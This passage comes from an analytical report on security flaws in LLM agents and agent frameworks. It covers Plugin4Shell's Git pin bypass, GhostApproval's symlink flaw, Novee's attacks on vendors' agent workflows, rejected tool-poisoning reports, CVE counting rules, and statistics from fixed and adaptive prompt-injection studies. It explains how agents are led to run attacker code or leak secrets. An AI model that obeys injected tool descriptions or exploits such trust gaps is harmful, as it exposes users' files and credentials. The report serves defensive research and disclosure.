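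A broader survey reaches a similar conclusion about the types of flaw. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, examined 295 security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026 and that mentioned LLM-related components. An advisory is a public notice that describes a flaw and the affected versions. These were the most frequent types of weakness:

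| Weakness | Advisories |
|---|---|
| Code injection | 24 |
| Command injection | 22 |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 22 |
| Operating-system command injection | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting (malicious code in a web page) | 19 |
| Path traversal | 18 |

Shifat and colleagues found no new type of coding weakness specific to LLM systems. This is partly because advisories label each flaw with a category from an existing catalogue, so a new type of weakness would probably appear under the nearest old label. In one advisory, for example, the label "code injection" correctly described the defect but not that it was reached through a prompt template.

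To recover some of this missing information, two of the researchers read a random sample of 100 advisories about packages that run LLMs or often support them. They found prompt injection in 18. In ten of the 18, the software also handled the model's output unsafely, in ten it gave the model too much power to act, and in seven of the 18 it did both. A model that resisted the injection might have prevented some of these attacks, but changing the surrounding code might have prevented them too.

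Supply-chain risk was the most common label, with 44 advisories. It covers weaknesses in dependencies, plugins and other supporting software, and gives little indication of whether a model has to act. The 82 advisories without a prompt-injection label may still involve a model, because that label records how an attacker manipulates a model, not whether the exploit needs one. The 18% is therefore not comparable with the 1.4% from Ma and colleagues' dataset.

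These databases also don't show whether most security problems in agents come from code, because a maintainer can publish an advisory for a package with a missing check, but a model's tendency to obey hidden text doesn't usually get one. The papers that Hossain and colleagues reviewed leaned towards prompt injection instead. Both collections reflect what their contributors look for.

### How many agents are exposed

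A code trace with a working patch is much stronger evidence of where a flaw lies than a model swap. Porat identified the line of LangGraph's code that built the unsafe query, and repairing the injection broke the attack chain. Other researchers independently found two of the three flaws. Cai and colleagues' attacks on OpenClaw worked with five more models, but either a flaw in the framework or a shared tendency of the models to obey instructions could explain that result.

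A patch can also miss part of a flaw. Ma and colleagues describe a chat application that displayed HTML from a model without removing malicious code. An AI repair tool added a check that blocked three versions of the attack, but messages that had already been formatted bypassed it. The developers' own fix put the protection at the point of display, which every message must pass through.

Even a complete trace doesn't show how many agents an attacker could reach. The LangGraph exploit works only on self-hosted applications that save their state in SQLite and let users control the filter for searching old states. The third flaw affects similar applications that use Redis. LangChain's managed service uses a different database and isn't vulnerable. Porat reports more than 50 million downloads of LangGraph a month, but that figure includes downloads for an unknown number of applications that never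 expose the search function.

Exposure varies just as much among the other flaws. Google issued a CVE for the ADK approval flaw but not for the one in resumable sessions. According to Ingber and Ivgi, this was because only the approval flaw affected the default configuration. Microsoft's framework was not yet generally available when Check Point reported its flaw, so few agents built on it may have been deployed. *The Runtime Is the Bug* notes that the advisory for LangGraph's deserialisation flaw reports no known exploitation. The CoreBreak advisories don't address whether anyone exploited the flaws before they were fixed.

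Check Point argues that old types of flaw become much more dangerous inside agent frameworks because agents have so much access. This is plausible, and a reason to fix the flaws quickly, but it concerns how much damage a successful attack can do, not how many agents are vulnerable. Check Point also sells security products, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem.

Fixes also reach users unevenly. AWS could fix its managed service for every customer at once, while users of an open-source framework have to install the new version themselves. About a fifth of the flaws had no fix when Shifat and colleagues collected their advisories. Some users may not learn that they need a fix. Tal says in the Claroty interview that Cloudflare fixed two critical flaws in the software that runs its customers' code but published no advisory. Cloudflare also distributes that software for people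 to run on their own servers, and anyone who had kept the January version would have had no notice that it was unsafe.

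## The same flaw in several companies' agents

CoreBreak showed that separate products can fail in the same way without sharing any faulty code. Similar failures have four possible causes, and two of them require each company to make its own repair.

### Four reasons for a common failure

| Reason | Evidence that identifies it | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| A shared library | The same faulty code is in every product | One fix to the library, which each product then installs |
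| A shared protocol | A product that follows the standard exactly still has the flaw | A change to the standard |
| A copied design convention | The code differs, but documents or dates show that one product imitated another | A separate fix in each product |
| The same mistake made independently | The code differs, and nothing links the designs | A separate fix in each product |

A shared library is the easiest explanation to prove, because researchers can compare the code or check which packages each product installs. The LangGraph flaws that Porat traced are an example, since every application on an affected version contains the same unsafe lines.

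Flaws in products with a common base don't always come from that base, though. BeyondMachines reports on IDEsaster, a group of more than 30 flaws that the researcher Ari Marzouk found in over ten AI coding products. The attacks used features of the code editors underneath the agents. An editor feature may be safe when only a person can use it but dangerous once an agent can too. In that case the fault lies in how each product connects its agent to the editor.

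Researchers can test for a protocol flaw by attacking a client that does exactly what the standard requires. If the attack works, the standard needs to change. MCP's maintainers made such a change in July 2026, when they required clients to check who had issued a login response. The fault is in the clients if the attack works only on those that skip a check the standard calls for.

Telling a copied convention from an independent mistake is much harder. Researchers need evidence of each product's history, such as documentation that refers to a competitor's format, and companies rarely publish this for closed software. Failing to find a link is weak evidence that none exists. If the products fail in different ways, that is a better sign that the mistakes were independent.

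ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* describes GhostApproval, a flaw that the security company Wiz found in six coding assistants. All six mishandled symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. A malicious project could use one to make an agent change a file outside the project folder. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf changed the file before the user could decline. Claude Code asked first, but it named the harmless-looking link instead of the file it pointed to. All six relied on a decades-old Unix feature, but the differences in their behavior make it unlikely that they had all copied one faulty routine.

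### How Plugin4Shell worked

AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, describes a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. AIR is a security company that sells a marketplace and a filter for agent plugins. A plugin is a package of extra instructions or tools that a user installs in an agent, usually from an online marketplace.

Plugins can change after review, so marketplaces pin each one to the version a reviewer approved by recording that version's hash, a long identifier. The agent then uses Git, a program that stores and retrieves versions of code, to fetch the version with that hash. If this works, users get the code the reviewer saw, even if the plugin's owner has since added something malicious.

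None of the four agents checked which version Git had delivered. In Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, someone who controlled the plugin's repository could create a branch (a named line of development) whose name Git would treat as the pinned hash. Git would then deliver the attacker's code, and the agent would treat the pin as intact. Gemini CLI retrieved the pinned version differently, but IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that an attacker could manipulate that step too, with an ambiguous reference. In both variants, the agent could have prevented the attack by comparing the loaded version with the pin before running anything.

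As with the LangGraph exploit, this attack didn't involve the model, so switching models would not have helped. The user didn't have to do anything, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace moved its pin to a newer version, the same faulty step ran again on plugins that people had already installed. The attacker's code then had the same access to files and internal systems as the employee who ran the agent.

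The attacker needed control of the plugin's repository, either by publishing a good plugin and later turning it malicious or by taking over someone else's. The branch variant also required the repository's host to accept a branch with such a name. AIR notes that GitHub rejects these names, while Bitbucket and privately run Git servers allow them.

AIR's researchers had working exploits against all four agents and say that "the chain is proven end to end" (Help Net Security, *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, 2026). In separate, earlier research, they planted a malicious skill (a set of instructions for an agent) that reached more than 26,000 agents, and found 925 skills whose repositories other people had taken over. That work shows that attackers can get control of popular add-ons, but it did not measure how many *pinned* plugins were stored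 on a service where the swap would have worked. AIR's claim that millions of agents were vulnerable is best read as a count of agents without the check.

### Why this is not a framework flaw

Plugin4Shell affected several vendors' agents because each company's own harness lacked the same check. The flaw was not in a shared agent framework, so Anthropic's patch protects Claude Code but not Copilot.

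The agents do share Git, and Git's handling of names made the attack possible. It would still be odd to call Git the faulty library, because this is its normal behaviour and an agent can use it safely by checking the result. Other agents have had similar problems. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws that could let Git settings in someone else's project run commands through seven coding agents. Four had no patch when the article appeared.

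The flaw can't come from a published plugin standard either. According to *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026), OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Anysphere (the maker of Cursor) published a common plugin format, Agent Plugins 1.0, on 6 August 2026. AIR had already found the flaw in May.

The remaining explanations are a copied convention and independent mistakes. AIR describes "a single mistake repeated across the industry", which fits both. Gemini CLI failed through a different mechanism, which suggests that Google made the mistake independently. Claude Code, Codex and Copilot failed in the same way, so their developers may have imitated one another's plugin systems, or each may have used the obvious Git command and assumed that it had worked. Only the products' development histories could show which happened.

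### The fixes and the dispute over Copilot

AIR told the four companies about the flaw in June. Their responses differ widely:

| Agent | Latest reported status |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix when AIR published |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned; Google has deprecated the product and points users to its successor, Antigravity |

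Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (6 October 2026) names the same versions of Claude Code and Codex. Help Net Security points out that anyone who keeps using Gemini CLI will remain exposed indefinitely.

GitHub and AIR's researchers disagree about where Copilot's protection should be. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, said its platform already blocks branches and tags that imitate hashes. The researchers replied that Copilot also supports repositories stored elsewhere, IlSoftware.it reports. Copilot users whose plugins all come from GitHub, who may be most users, are protected against the branch variant. But that protection comes from the storage service, so it doesn't cover plugins stored elsewhere.

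AIR is more convincing about the agent itself, since it reports a working exploit against Copilot and GitHub doesn't deny in its answer that the check is missing. How urgent the fix is depends on how many Copilot plugins come from other services, and neither side gives that number. A marketplace could also accept only plugins stored on GitHub. This would stop the branch variant in all three agents, but it would ban services that the agents officially support and would not help with Gemini CLI.

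### Novee's findings: different flaws with a similar pattern

In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee presented flaws in three of the same four products, but these flaws are a different kind of cross-vendor problem. *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a set of notes on his Black Hat talk, describes them as "three different failures, one shape". Meged attacked the automated workflows that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run on their own code repositories, where an agent reads reports from strangers and acts without anyone's approval.

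| Agent | What the harness wrongly trusted | How the company responded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Commands and websites on its own lists of safe ones | Patched it three times in about three months |
| Gemini CLI | A restriction on commands that it did not enforce when they ran | Redesigned how the product decides what to trust |
| Codex | A file that an earlier, less trusted stage could write | Separated the stages and made the sandbox read-only |

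The Codex case shows the pattern most clearly. One agent classified incoming reports and had no tools, because anyone could write to it. A second agent held a login token and acted on the classification. OpenAI's workflow checked the classification before passing it on, but the two agents shared a folder from which the second loaded an instruction file. An attacker could get the first agent to write that file, and the second agent would then follow the attacker's instructions even though the classification was valid and passed the check.

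Claude Code had 23 checks for suspicious text in commands, but none covered what an approved command could do through its own options. After Anthropic fixed that, Meged found that the harness let some commands read files outside the project. Anthropic first replied that this fell outside its threat model (the attacks it intended to prevent) because it had never meant the restriction to project files as a security barrier. Meged then leaked secrets by combining the file reading with a feature that published the agent's output. Anthropic blocked that method, and he found another way to get secrets out.

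In his interview with Help Net Security, he says that each of Anthropic's patches closed the specific hole, and he doesn't accuse the company of careless work. He objects that a company that pays a bounty for each finding can treat each one as isolated, whereas Google called its advisory an "Update to the Trust Model" and so addressed the design.

Meged describes a common pattern in which one part of the harness labels something safe and a more powerful part acts on the label. The pattern is useful to anyone auditing an agent, but it is weaker evidence of a common cause than Plugin4Shell. Comparing the loaded version with the pin would fix all four agents that AIR tested, but no single check would have fixed the three that Meged tested. Misplaced trust is such a general description that it fits many security flaws, including most of those in ordinary web software.

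Each company's flaw could also spread among its customers, because they copy its default workflow. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found similar configurations in over 100 public repositories. The companies have issued fixes, but Novee still advises anyone running such workflows to review them and limit the login tokens' permissions.

### How the CVE Program counts shared flaws

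The CVE Program, which oversees CVE identifiers, has to decide whether a problem in four products is one flaw or four. The main test in its current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on 25 August, is whether developers can fix the flaws independently of each other. A numbering authority is an organisation that may assign identifiers, and many software companies are authorities for their own products.

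| Situation | Identifiers |
|---|---|
| Several products contain the same vulnerable code | One, which the products share |
| Several products have the same flaw but no vulnerable code in common | Normally one for each product |
| Products use another product's function or specification unsafely, and a safe way exists | One for each vulnerable implementation |
| Products use another product's function or specification, and no safe way exists | One in total |

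If an authority can't tell whether the products share code or whether a safe way exists, it should normally assign separate identifiers. Semgrep's *The CVE program’s new rules* quotes the rule on shared code, with the same wording, from an earlier edition.

These rules distinguish flaws that come from a shared library from those that companies introduced separately, and flaws in a protocol from careless use of a sound one. They don't distinguish a copied convention from an independent mistake, because in both cases each company has to fix its own code.

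By these rules, Plugin4Shell should have four identifiers. The four agents use a function of another product, Git, and left out a check that would have made this use safe, so each vulnerable agent needs its own identifier. The count would still be four if Git were disregarded and the products were treated as having the same flaw, unless some of them turned out to share the vulnerable code.

The lack of a fix wouldn't change the count, because authorities should assign identifiers even to unfixed flaws. The rules extend this to products that no longer receive fixes, such as Gemini CLI. If the authority responsible for Copilot declined to assign an identifier, a supervising organisation within the programme would have to decide for itself whether a vulnerability exists, because the flaw is public.

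Earlier cases fit the same approach. Amazon Q Developer and Cursor received separate identifiers for GhostApproval, and the IDEsaster investigation led to 24.

The number of CVE identifiers is therefore a poor measure of the number of causes. Someone who sorted CVE records by company would find Plugin4Shell under four companies and might mistake it for four vendor-specific flaws. A faulty line in a popular framework would get a single record, even if thousands of agents contained it.

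### Five rejected reports

A vulnerability can be counted only after someone accepts that it is one. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations before publishing their tool-poisoning study. The organisations rejected all five, but for different reasons.

The maintainers of the MCP software development kit (SDK) responded to a report about rug pulls (tools changed after approval) by saying that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". This agrees with the MCP specification, which makes the host responsible for consent. It also makes technical sense, because a malicious server could choose not to announce the change.

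LangChain rejected two reports. It replied to the first that its library should pass on what the server supplies unchanged, and that this is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". The second report was that LangChain's own code didn't check whether a tool call's arguments match the tool's schema. LangChain closed it because the code was "functioning as intended". The first reply is a defensible view of what an adapter should do, but the second is harder to defend on that ground, because checking the form of a call doesn't require judging what a description means.

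Microsoft's reply was about AutoGen, although the study measured its offshoot AG2. Microsoft said that an attacker "must already control the MCP server" and that AutoGen's documentation describes such servers as trusted. The developer of the Haystack framework, deepset, called the problem "trusted configuration behavior rather than a framework vulnerability". It expects users to vet outside MCP servers like any other outside service, but it promised to clarify its documentation.

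Shaikh and Montaruli answer that whoever maintains each layer holds the next one responsible, which creates a "structural accountability vacuum". They argue that users get MCP servers from public packages and registries, so the trust assumed by Microsoft and deepset is often missing. The remaining defense is the model's own resistance, which varies enormously and can change with any update, and no provider guarantees it by contract.

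"Vacuum" may be too strong a word, because the replies are fairly consistent in leaving responsibility to whoever builds the finished agent and chooses its servers. However, that person may be a developer who assumed that the framework had already dealt with the problem. Shaikh and Montaruli read LangChain's replies as passing responsibility to the model providers, but the sentences they quote don't mention model providers.

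### Whether a tool server counts as trusted

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability partly as something that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". If a framework's policy is that users connect only servers they trust, an attack by a malicious server doesn't violate it, but if the policy is that a server may offer tools but not direct the agent, the same attack clearly does. People can therefore agree on every fact about the attack and still disagree about whether the framework has a vulnerability.

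Microsoft's argument is strongest for servers that run on the user's own computer, as they did in the study. A malicious program there can often read the user's files by itself, so poisoning a tool description may gain the attacker little. The owner of a remote server, by contrast, controls only the text the server sends, and a poisoned description can give them access to files on a computer they could not otherwise reach. The CVE rules give "an increase in access for an attacker" as an example of a security impact. Shaikh and Montaruli note that the poisoned text would be the same over a remote connection, but they didn't test one.

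Trust also has limits. A company might trust a weather server to report the weather but not to decide what happens to the company's passwords. And a server that deserved trust when it was installed may later change hands, as AIR found with skills.

Better documentation, which deepset has promised, would help users who read it, but the attack would still work. It would also strengthen the case that no vulnerability exists, because the CVE rules let an authority exclude default settings that are consistently well documented and widely known.

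Anthropic made a similar argument about GhostApproval. It rejected Wiz's report because the user had chosen to trust the project folder and had approved the change. But the approval prompt had named the wrong file, even though the agent had already identified the real target in its reasoning, so the user had agreed to a different change. Amazon, Cursor and Google treated the same type of flaw as serious and fixed it. Anthropic added a warning around the time Wiz revealed its findings, and ITPro reports that current versions of Claude Code identify a link's real target.

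Rejections like these are common when several companies receive the same findings. Cymulate's *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* describes how several makers of coding tools responded to its reports. One engaged fully, another paid a bounty but gave the fix low priority, and the rest closed the reports with little technical discussion. Cymulate sells security products, and its account gives only its side.

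Part of the MCP dispute could be settled without deciding whom to trust. Shaikh and Montaruli propose that a framework store a hash of each tool's description when a server first supplies it, and alert the user or refuse the tool if the description later changes. This wouldn't stop a server that was malicious from the start, but it would expose a rug pull even if the server never announced the change. Plugin4Shell shows why the framework would have to compare the stored hash with the description it is about to give the model.

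## How far the results generalise

Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models, Cai and colleagues added five to their original test, and AIR attacked four agents. Whether the findings apply to other models and agents depends on how the researchers chose what to test, how independent their results are, how hard they attacked, and what else changed along with the model.

### From five providers to all providers

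Suppose researchers pick five model providers at random, test one model from each, and the attack works on all five. If a share *p* of all providers is affected, the probability of this result is *p*<sup>5</sup>, which is below 5% when *p* is less than 0.05<sup>1/5</sup>, or about 55%. The researchers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that at least about 55% of providers are affected. If the attack works on all *n* providers tested, the lower bound is 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

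| Providers tested, all affected | Lower bound on the share affected |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

If one of the five providers resists, the bound drops from 55% to 34%.

Cai and colleagues got five successes from five providers, but they don't explain how they chose the providers. Without random selection, even the 55% lower bound may not hold. They also tested only one model from each provider, and its result may not apply to the provider's other models. In the tool-poisoning study, DeepSeek's two models differed by 40 percentage points.

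Shaikh and Montaruli tested eleven of the roughly 50 frameworks that support MCP, choosing ones with more than 500,000 downloads a month. None of the eleven checked tool descriptions. If they were a random sample, this would support the claim that at least 76% of frameworks don't. But popular frameworks may be more or less secure than obscure ones. The choice of models was also limited, because all 18 were run through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models. That may be why the test included only one Google model, Gemma 3 27B, and no Gemini models.

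This matters for claims about frameworks or providers in general, but not to someone who uses one of the eleven frameworks. Researchers should either list the whole population and draw from it at random, or limit their claims to the products they tested.

### Thousands of runs, eighteen models

The 9,215 verdicts in the tool-poisoning study are not independent. If Claude Fable 5 has resisted 44 scenarios, it will very probably resist the 45th, so the 45th run adds much less information than a run with a new model would.

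If all the verdicts were independent, the overall ASR of 22.9% would have a margin of error of about 0.9 points. Treating each model's rate as a single observation instead gives an average of 22.7% and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 31%, which is about as precise as 110 independent runs. Even this interval assumes that the 18 models are a random sample, and it does not account for their coming from only nine providers.

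The 45 scenarios are not independent either. In 26 of them, the attacker's instruction is in the tool's description, so a model that ignores instructions placed there will resist many of them. Repeating the whole experiment reduces the noise in each result but adds no new models or scenarios.

Treating runs as independent can either understate or overstate the evidence for a difference between frameworks. Nearly the same models and scenarios ran in every framework, so most of the differences between models cancel out when frameworks are compared. A test that assumes independence counts those differences as noise and may miss a real framework effect. But the effect of a framework can also vary between models, and with only 18 models to show how much, the same test can make the result look more certain than it is. A grouped analysis deals with both problems by calculating the difference between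 two frameworks separately for each model, then checking how consistent the 18 differences are.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) shows how to estimate uncertainty when the same models appear in many comparisons. The study compared 38 models in 703 pairs, with each model appearing in 37 of them. Tieman and Markou drew 38 models at random with replacement, recalculated the result from the pairs those models formed, and repeated this 2,000 times. A researcher could do the same with the tool-poisoning results by drawing whole models and whole scenarios instead of single runs. The resulting interval would show how much the conclusion depends on which models and scenarios were included in the study.

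### Models that fail alike

The 55% bound also holds only if the providers' models fail independently. They may not, because providers train on much of the same public text, use similar methods and sometimes train on one another's outputs. If three of the five models were derived from the same model, the sample would contain only three independent results, and the bound would drop to 37%.

Weaknesses that models share also make it harder to attribute a flaw to the framework. Suppose each of five models has a 50% chance of falling for an attack, and the framework has no effect. If the models are independent, all five will fail only about 3% of the time, so five failures would strongly suggest another cause. If they all have the same weakness from the same training text, all five will fail half the time, so five failures would be much weaker evidence of another cause.

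Several studies have measured how often models make the same mistakes on exam-style questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

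Sharing a developer raised agreement by only 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, so most of the agreement also occurs between companies. More accurate models agreed more often, even when different companies made them. Models from different companies may sometimes be nearly the same. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

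Random choice is a rather low standard because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou allowed for this by using the other models' wrong answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. On their scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The pairs of models whose writing was most similar in structure averaged 0.167, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086. Choosing models that write differently might therefore reduce shared failures, but probably wouldn't eliminate them.

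Taking a vote among models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident errors, though the sample was small and some comparisons were not statistically significant.

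These figures come from exam questions, so they don't measure how often models share a weakness to prompt injection. But they give reason to doubt that models from five companies provide five independent tests. A useful control is to run the same attack on the same models without the framework. If they fail just as often, the fact that they all failed with the framework isn't evidence of a flaw specific to it.

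### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Most of the studies that compare models or frameworks replay a fixed set of attacks. A model may resist a published attack only because its training data included similar text. A real attacker can also use an adaptive attack, changing the wording after a failure.

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. They started with malicious instructions mostly taken from real websites, then adapted the ones that failed.

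| Model | ASR of the original text, one attempt | ASR after adaptation, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

The fixed attacks understated the risk and ranked the models misleadingly. Kimi K2 appeared safer than Claude Sonnet 5 in those tests, but it failed more often than any other model when the attacker adapted.

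Some of the increase may come from the extra attempts rather than the new wording. If Kimi K2 had a 0.59% chance of failing on each of 64 independent attempts, it would fail at least once about 32% of the time, far less than the observed 95.41%. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 5 gives 73%, more than the observed 30.66%, so its attempts were evidently not independent. Repeating the original text 64 times would have been a fairer comparison.

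The study also provides evidence about security, which the exam questions do not. The adapted attacks succeeded against all seven models, which come from five companies, on 284 tasks (27.73%). If the models had failed independently, this would have happened on about 12% of tasks. Some tasks were easier to attack because the attacker only needed to change the agent's answer, not make it perform an action. Allowing for this raises the expected figure to about 18%, still well below the observed rate. On about 90% of the tasks where Claude Sonnet 5 failed, every other model failed too. Other differences in difficulty between tasks could explain part of the overlap, but a model that resists most attacks can evidently still share its remaining weaknesses with other models.

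Results also depend on the strength of the attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used different models to attack the same 100 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the target called an unrelated, usually harmless tool with the right arguments, so the success rates don't measure data theft.

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 attempts |
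|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 99% | 99% |

Tests with only the weaker attacker would have made Gemini 4 Argon seem immune. They also could not have shown whether a framework's permission checks work with this model, because there would have been nothing for the checks to block.

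Defences that work well against fixed attacks often do much worse against adaptive ones. Kurakin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks raised attack success rates against twelve defences from nearly 0% to over 90%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive attack success rates of up to 50.0% against defences that had low rates under fixed attacks. Its adaptive tests used 40 cases already known to be vulnerable, so 50.0% probably overstates the average risk.

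*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how the test method can affect the choice between fixing the model and fixing the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all eventually leaked every secret, although Claude took longer. The only one of nine defence set-ups that held was a filter in the application's code, which checked responses before delivery and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. In a short test with fixed attacks, the models might have seemed able to protect secrets that a persistent attacker could extract.

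Adaptive attacks shouldn't replace fixed ones entirely. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that its adaptive attack sometimes succeeded less often than a fixed one, mostly against weak defences, because blunt commands worked better there. Researchers should report results for both, and give the attacker the same number of attempts against every combination of model and framework. They should also try each successful attack on the other combinations.

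### What arrives with a model

A customer rarely gets a model by itself. The provider may add content filters, a cloud company may run the service, and a proxy may relay requests. When researchers change the model, some of these can change too, and the "model effect" then includes the effects of those changes.

In the tool-poisoning study, the provider's filter, not Claude Fable 5 itself, blocked some requests. Another scenario used a tool name that contained a line break and an HTML comment. Bedrock rejected this name in seven of the set-ups, and AG2's own check also rejected it. Bedrock's rejection would protect Bedrock customers, but it isn't evidence about the models, and another cloud service might accept the name. Four of the twelve set-ups couldn't run GPT-5.5 because they didn't support the interface it required, so the framework averages don't all cover the same models.

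Kurakin and colleagues turned off Google's external defences for their main tests, which makes the results better evidence about the Gemini models but worse evidence about Google's products. In a smaller test, they attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with those defences on and succeeded in only 6 of 80 scenarios, compared with 97% to 99% in the main test. The smaller test also used different scenarios, another attacking model and only 25 attempts, so the difference can't be credited to the defences alone.

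Researchers could separate these effects by running the same model with the provider's filters on and off, where the provider allows it, and recording which component stopped each attack. They could also compare an open-weight model on a cloud service with a copy they download and run on their own computer. If they can't do either, they should attribute the result to the service as a whole.

### Changes under the same name

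Shaikh and Montaruli ran their experiment on 22–24 July 2026. They recorded the exact version of each framework, such as LangChain 1.5.0, so others can install the same code. But eight of their model names had no date, and the provider may later use the same name for a newer model. Other researchers can therefore reproduce the framework setup more reliably than the model setup.

A failed replication is hard to interpret because the provider may have retrained the model or changed a filter, or the original result may have been chance. A framework's default settings can also change, so a developer who installs the newest version may get different tools or permissions from those in the study.

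Researchers can reduce the problem by using dated model versions and saving the complete settings. They can also include at least one open-weight model as a reference and repeat a small part of the test regularly. If the results for the reference model stay the same while those for a closed model change, the cause is probably the closed model or its provider's service, not the framework.

### A study that could show a framework-level cause

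Suppose researchers suspect that agents built on one framework leak private files because it doesn't check where outgoing data goes. A convincing study would have these features:

1. The researchers list the relevant providers and the agents built on the framework, and draw from both lists at random. Fourteen providers, all affected, would support a claim about at least 80% of them if their failures were independent.
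2. They test at least three agents that different developers built on the framework. They also test the same models without it.
3. They run each agent with and without the missing check and change nothing else.
4. They use fixed and adaptive attacks, with the same number of attempts for every combination. The adaptive attacker knows about the new check and tries to get around it.
5. They record each stage of the attack, from the payload's entry into the context to the arrival of the planted secret.
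6. They include ordinary tasks as well as attacks.
7. They calculate uncertainty by resampling whole models, agents and scenarios.

The claim would be well supported if adding the check stopped the secret from arriving while the models continued to issue harmful calls. If 59 independent harmful calls reached the check and none got through, the researchers could say with 95% confidence that the check fails on less than 5% of such calls. If the models stopped issuing harmful calls once the check was added, the new code might have altered their context, and the researchers would need to investigate that first.

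The fixed part of such a study is feasible. Testing 14 models in three agents, with and without the check, in 20 scenarios repeated five times, would take 8,400 runs. That is fewer than the 9,720 combinations in the tool-poisoning study, although the adaptive attacks and the controls would add more runs.

The researchers would need to publish:

- the lists they drew from, and any model or agent they dropped;
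- the versions, dates, settings, filters and cloud services;
- the code for the check and for the oracle;
- the result of every run, including errors, with its transcript;
- the text of every attack and the number of attempts it took.

The last item is the hardest to provide. Kurakin and colleagues point out that most researchers with adaptive attacks withhold their code or attacking models for fear of misuse, which prevents others from repeating the tests on new models. Publishing the attacks after the framework's maintainers release a fix would reduce that risk. Until then, the researchers could give the attacks to an independent laboratory to repeat the test.
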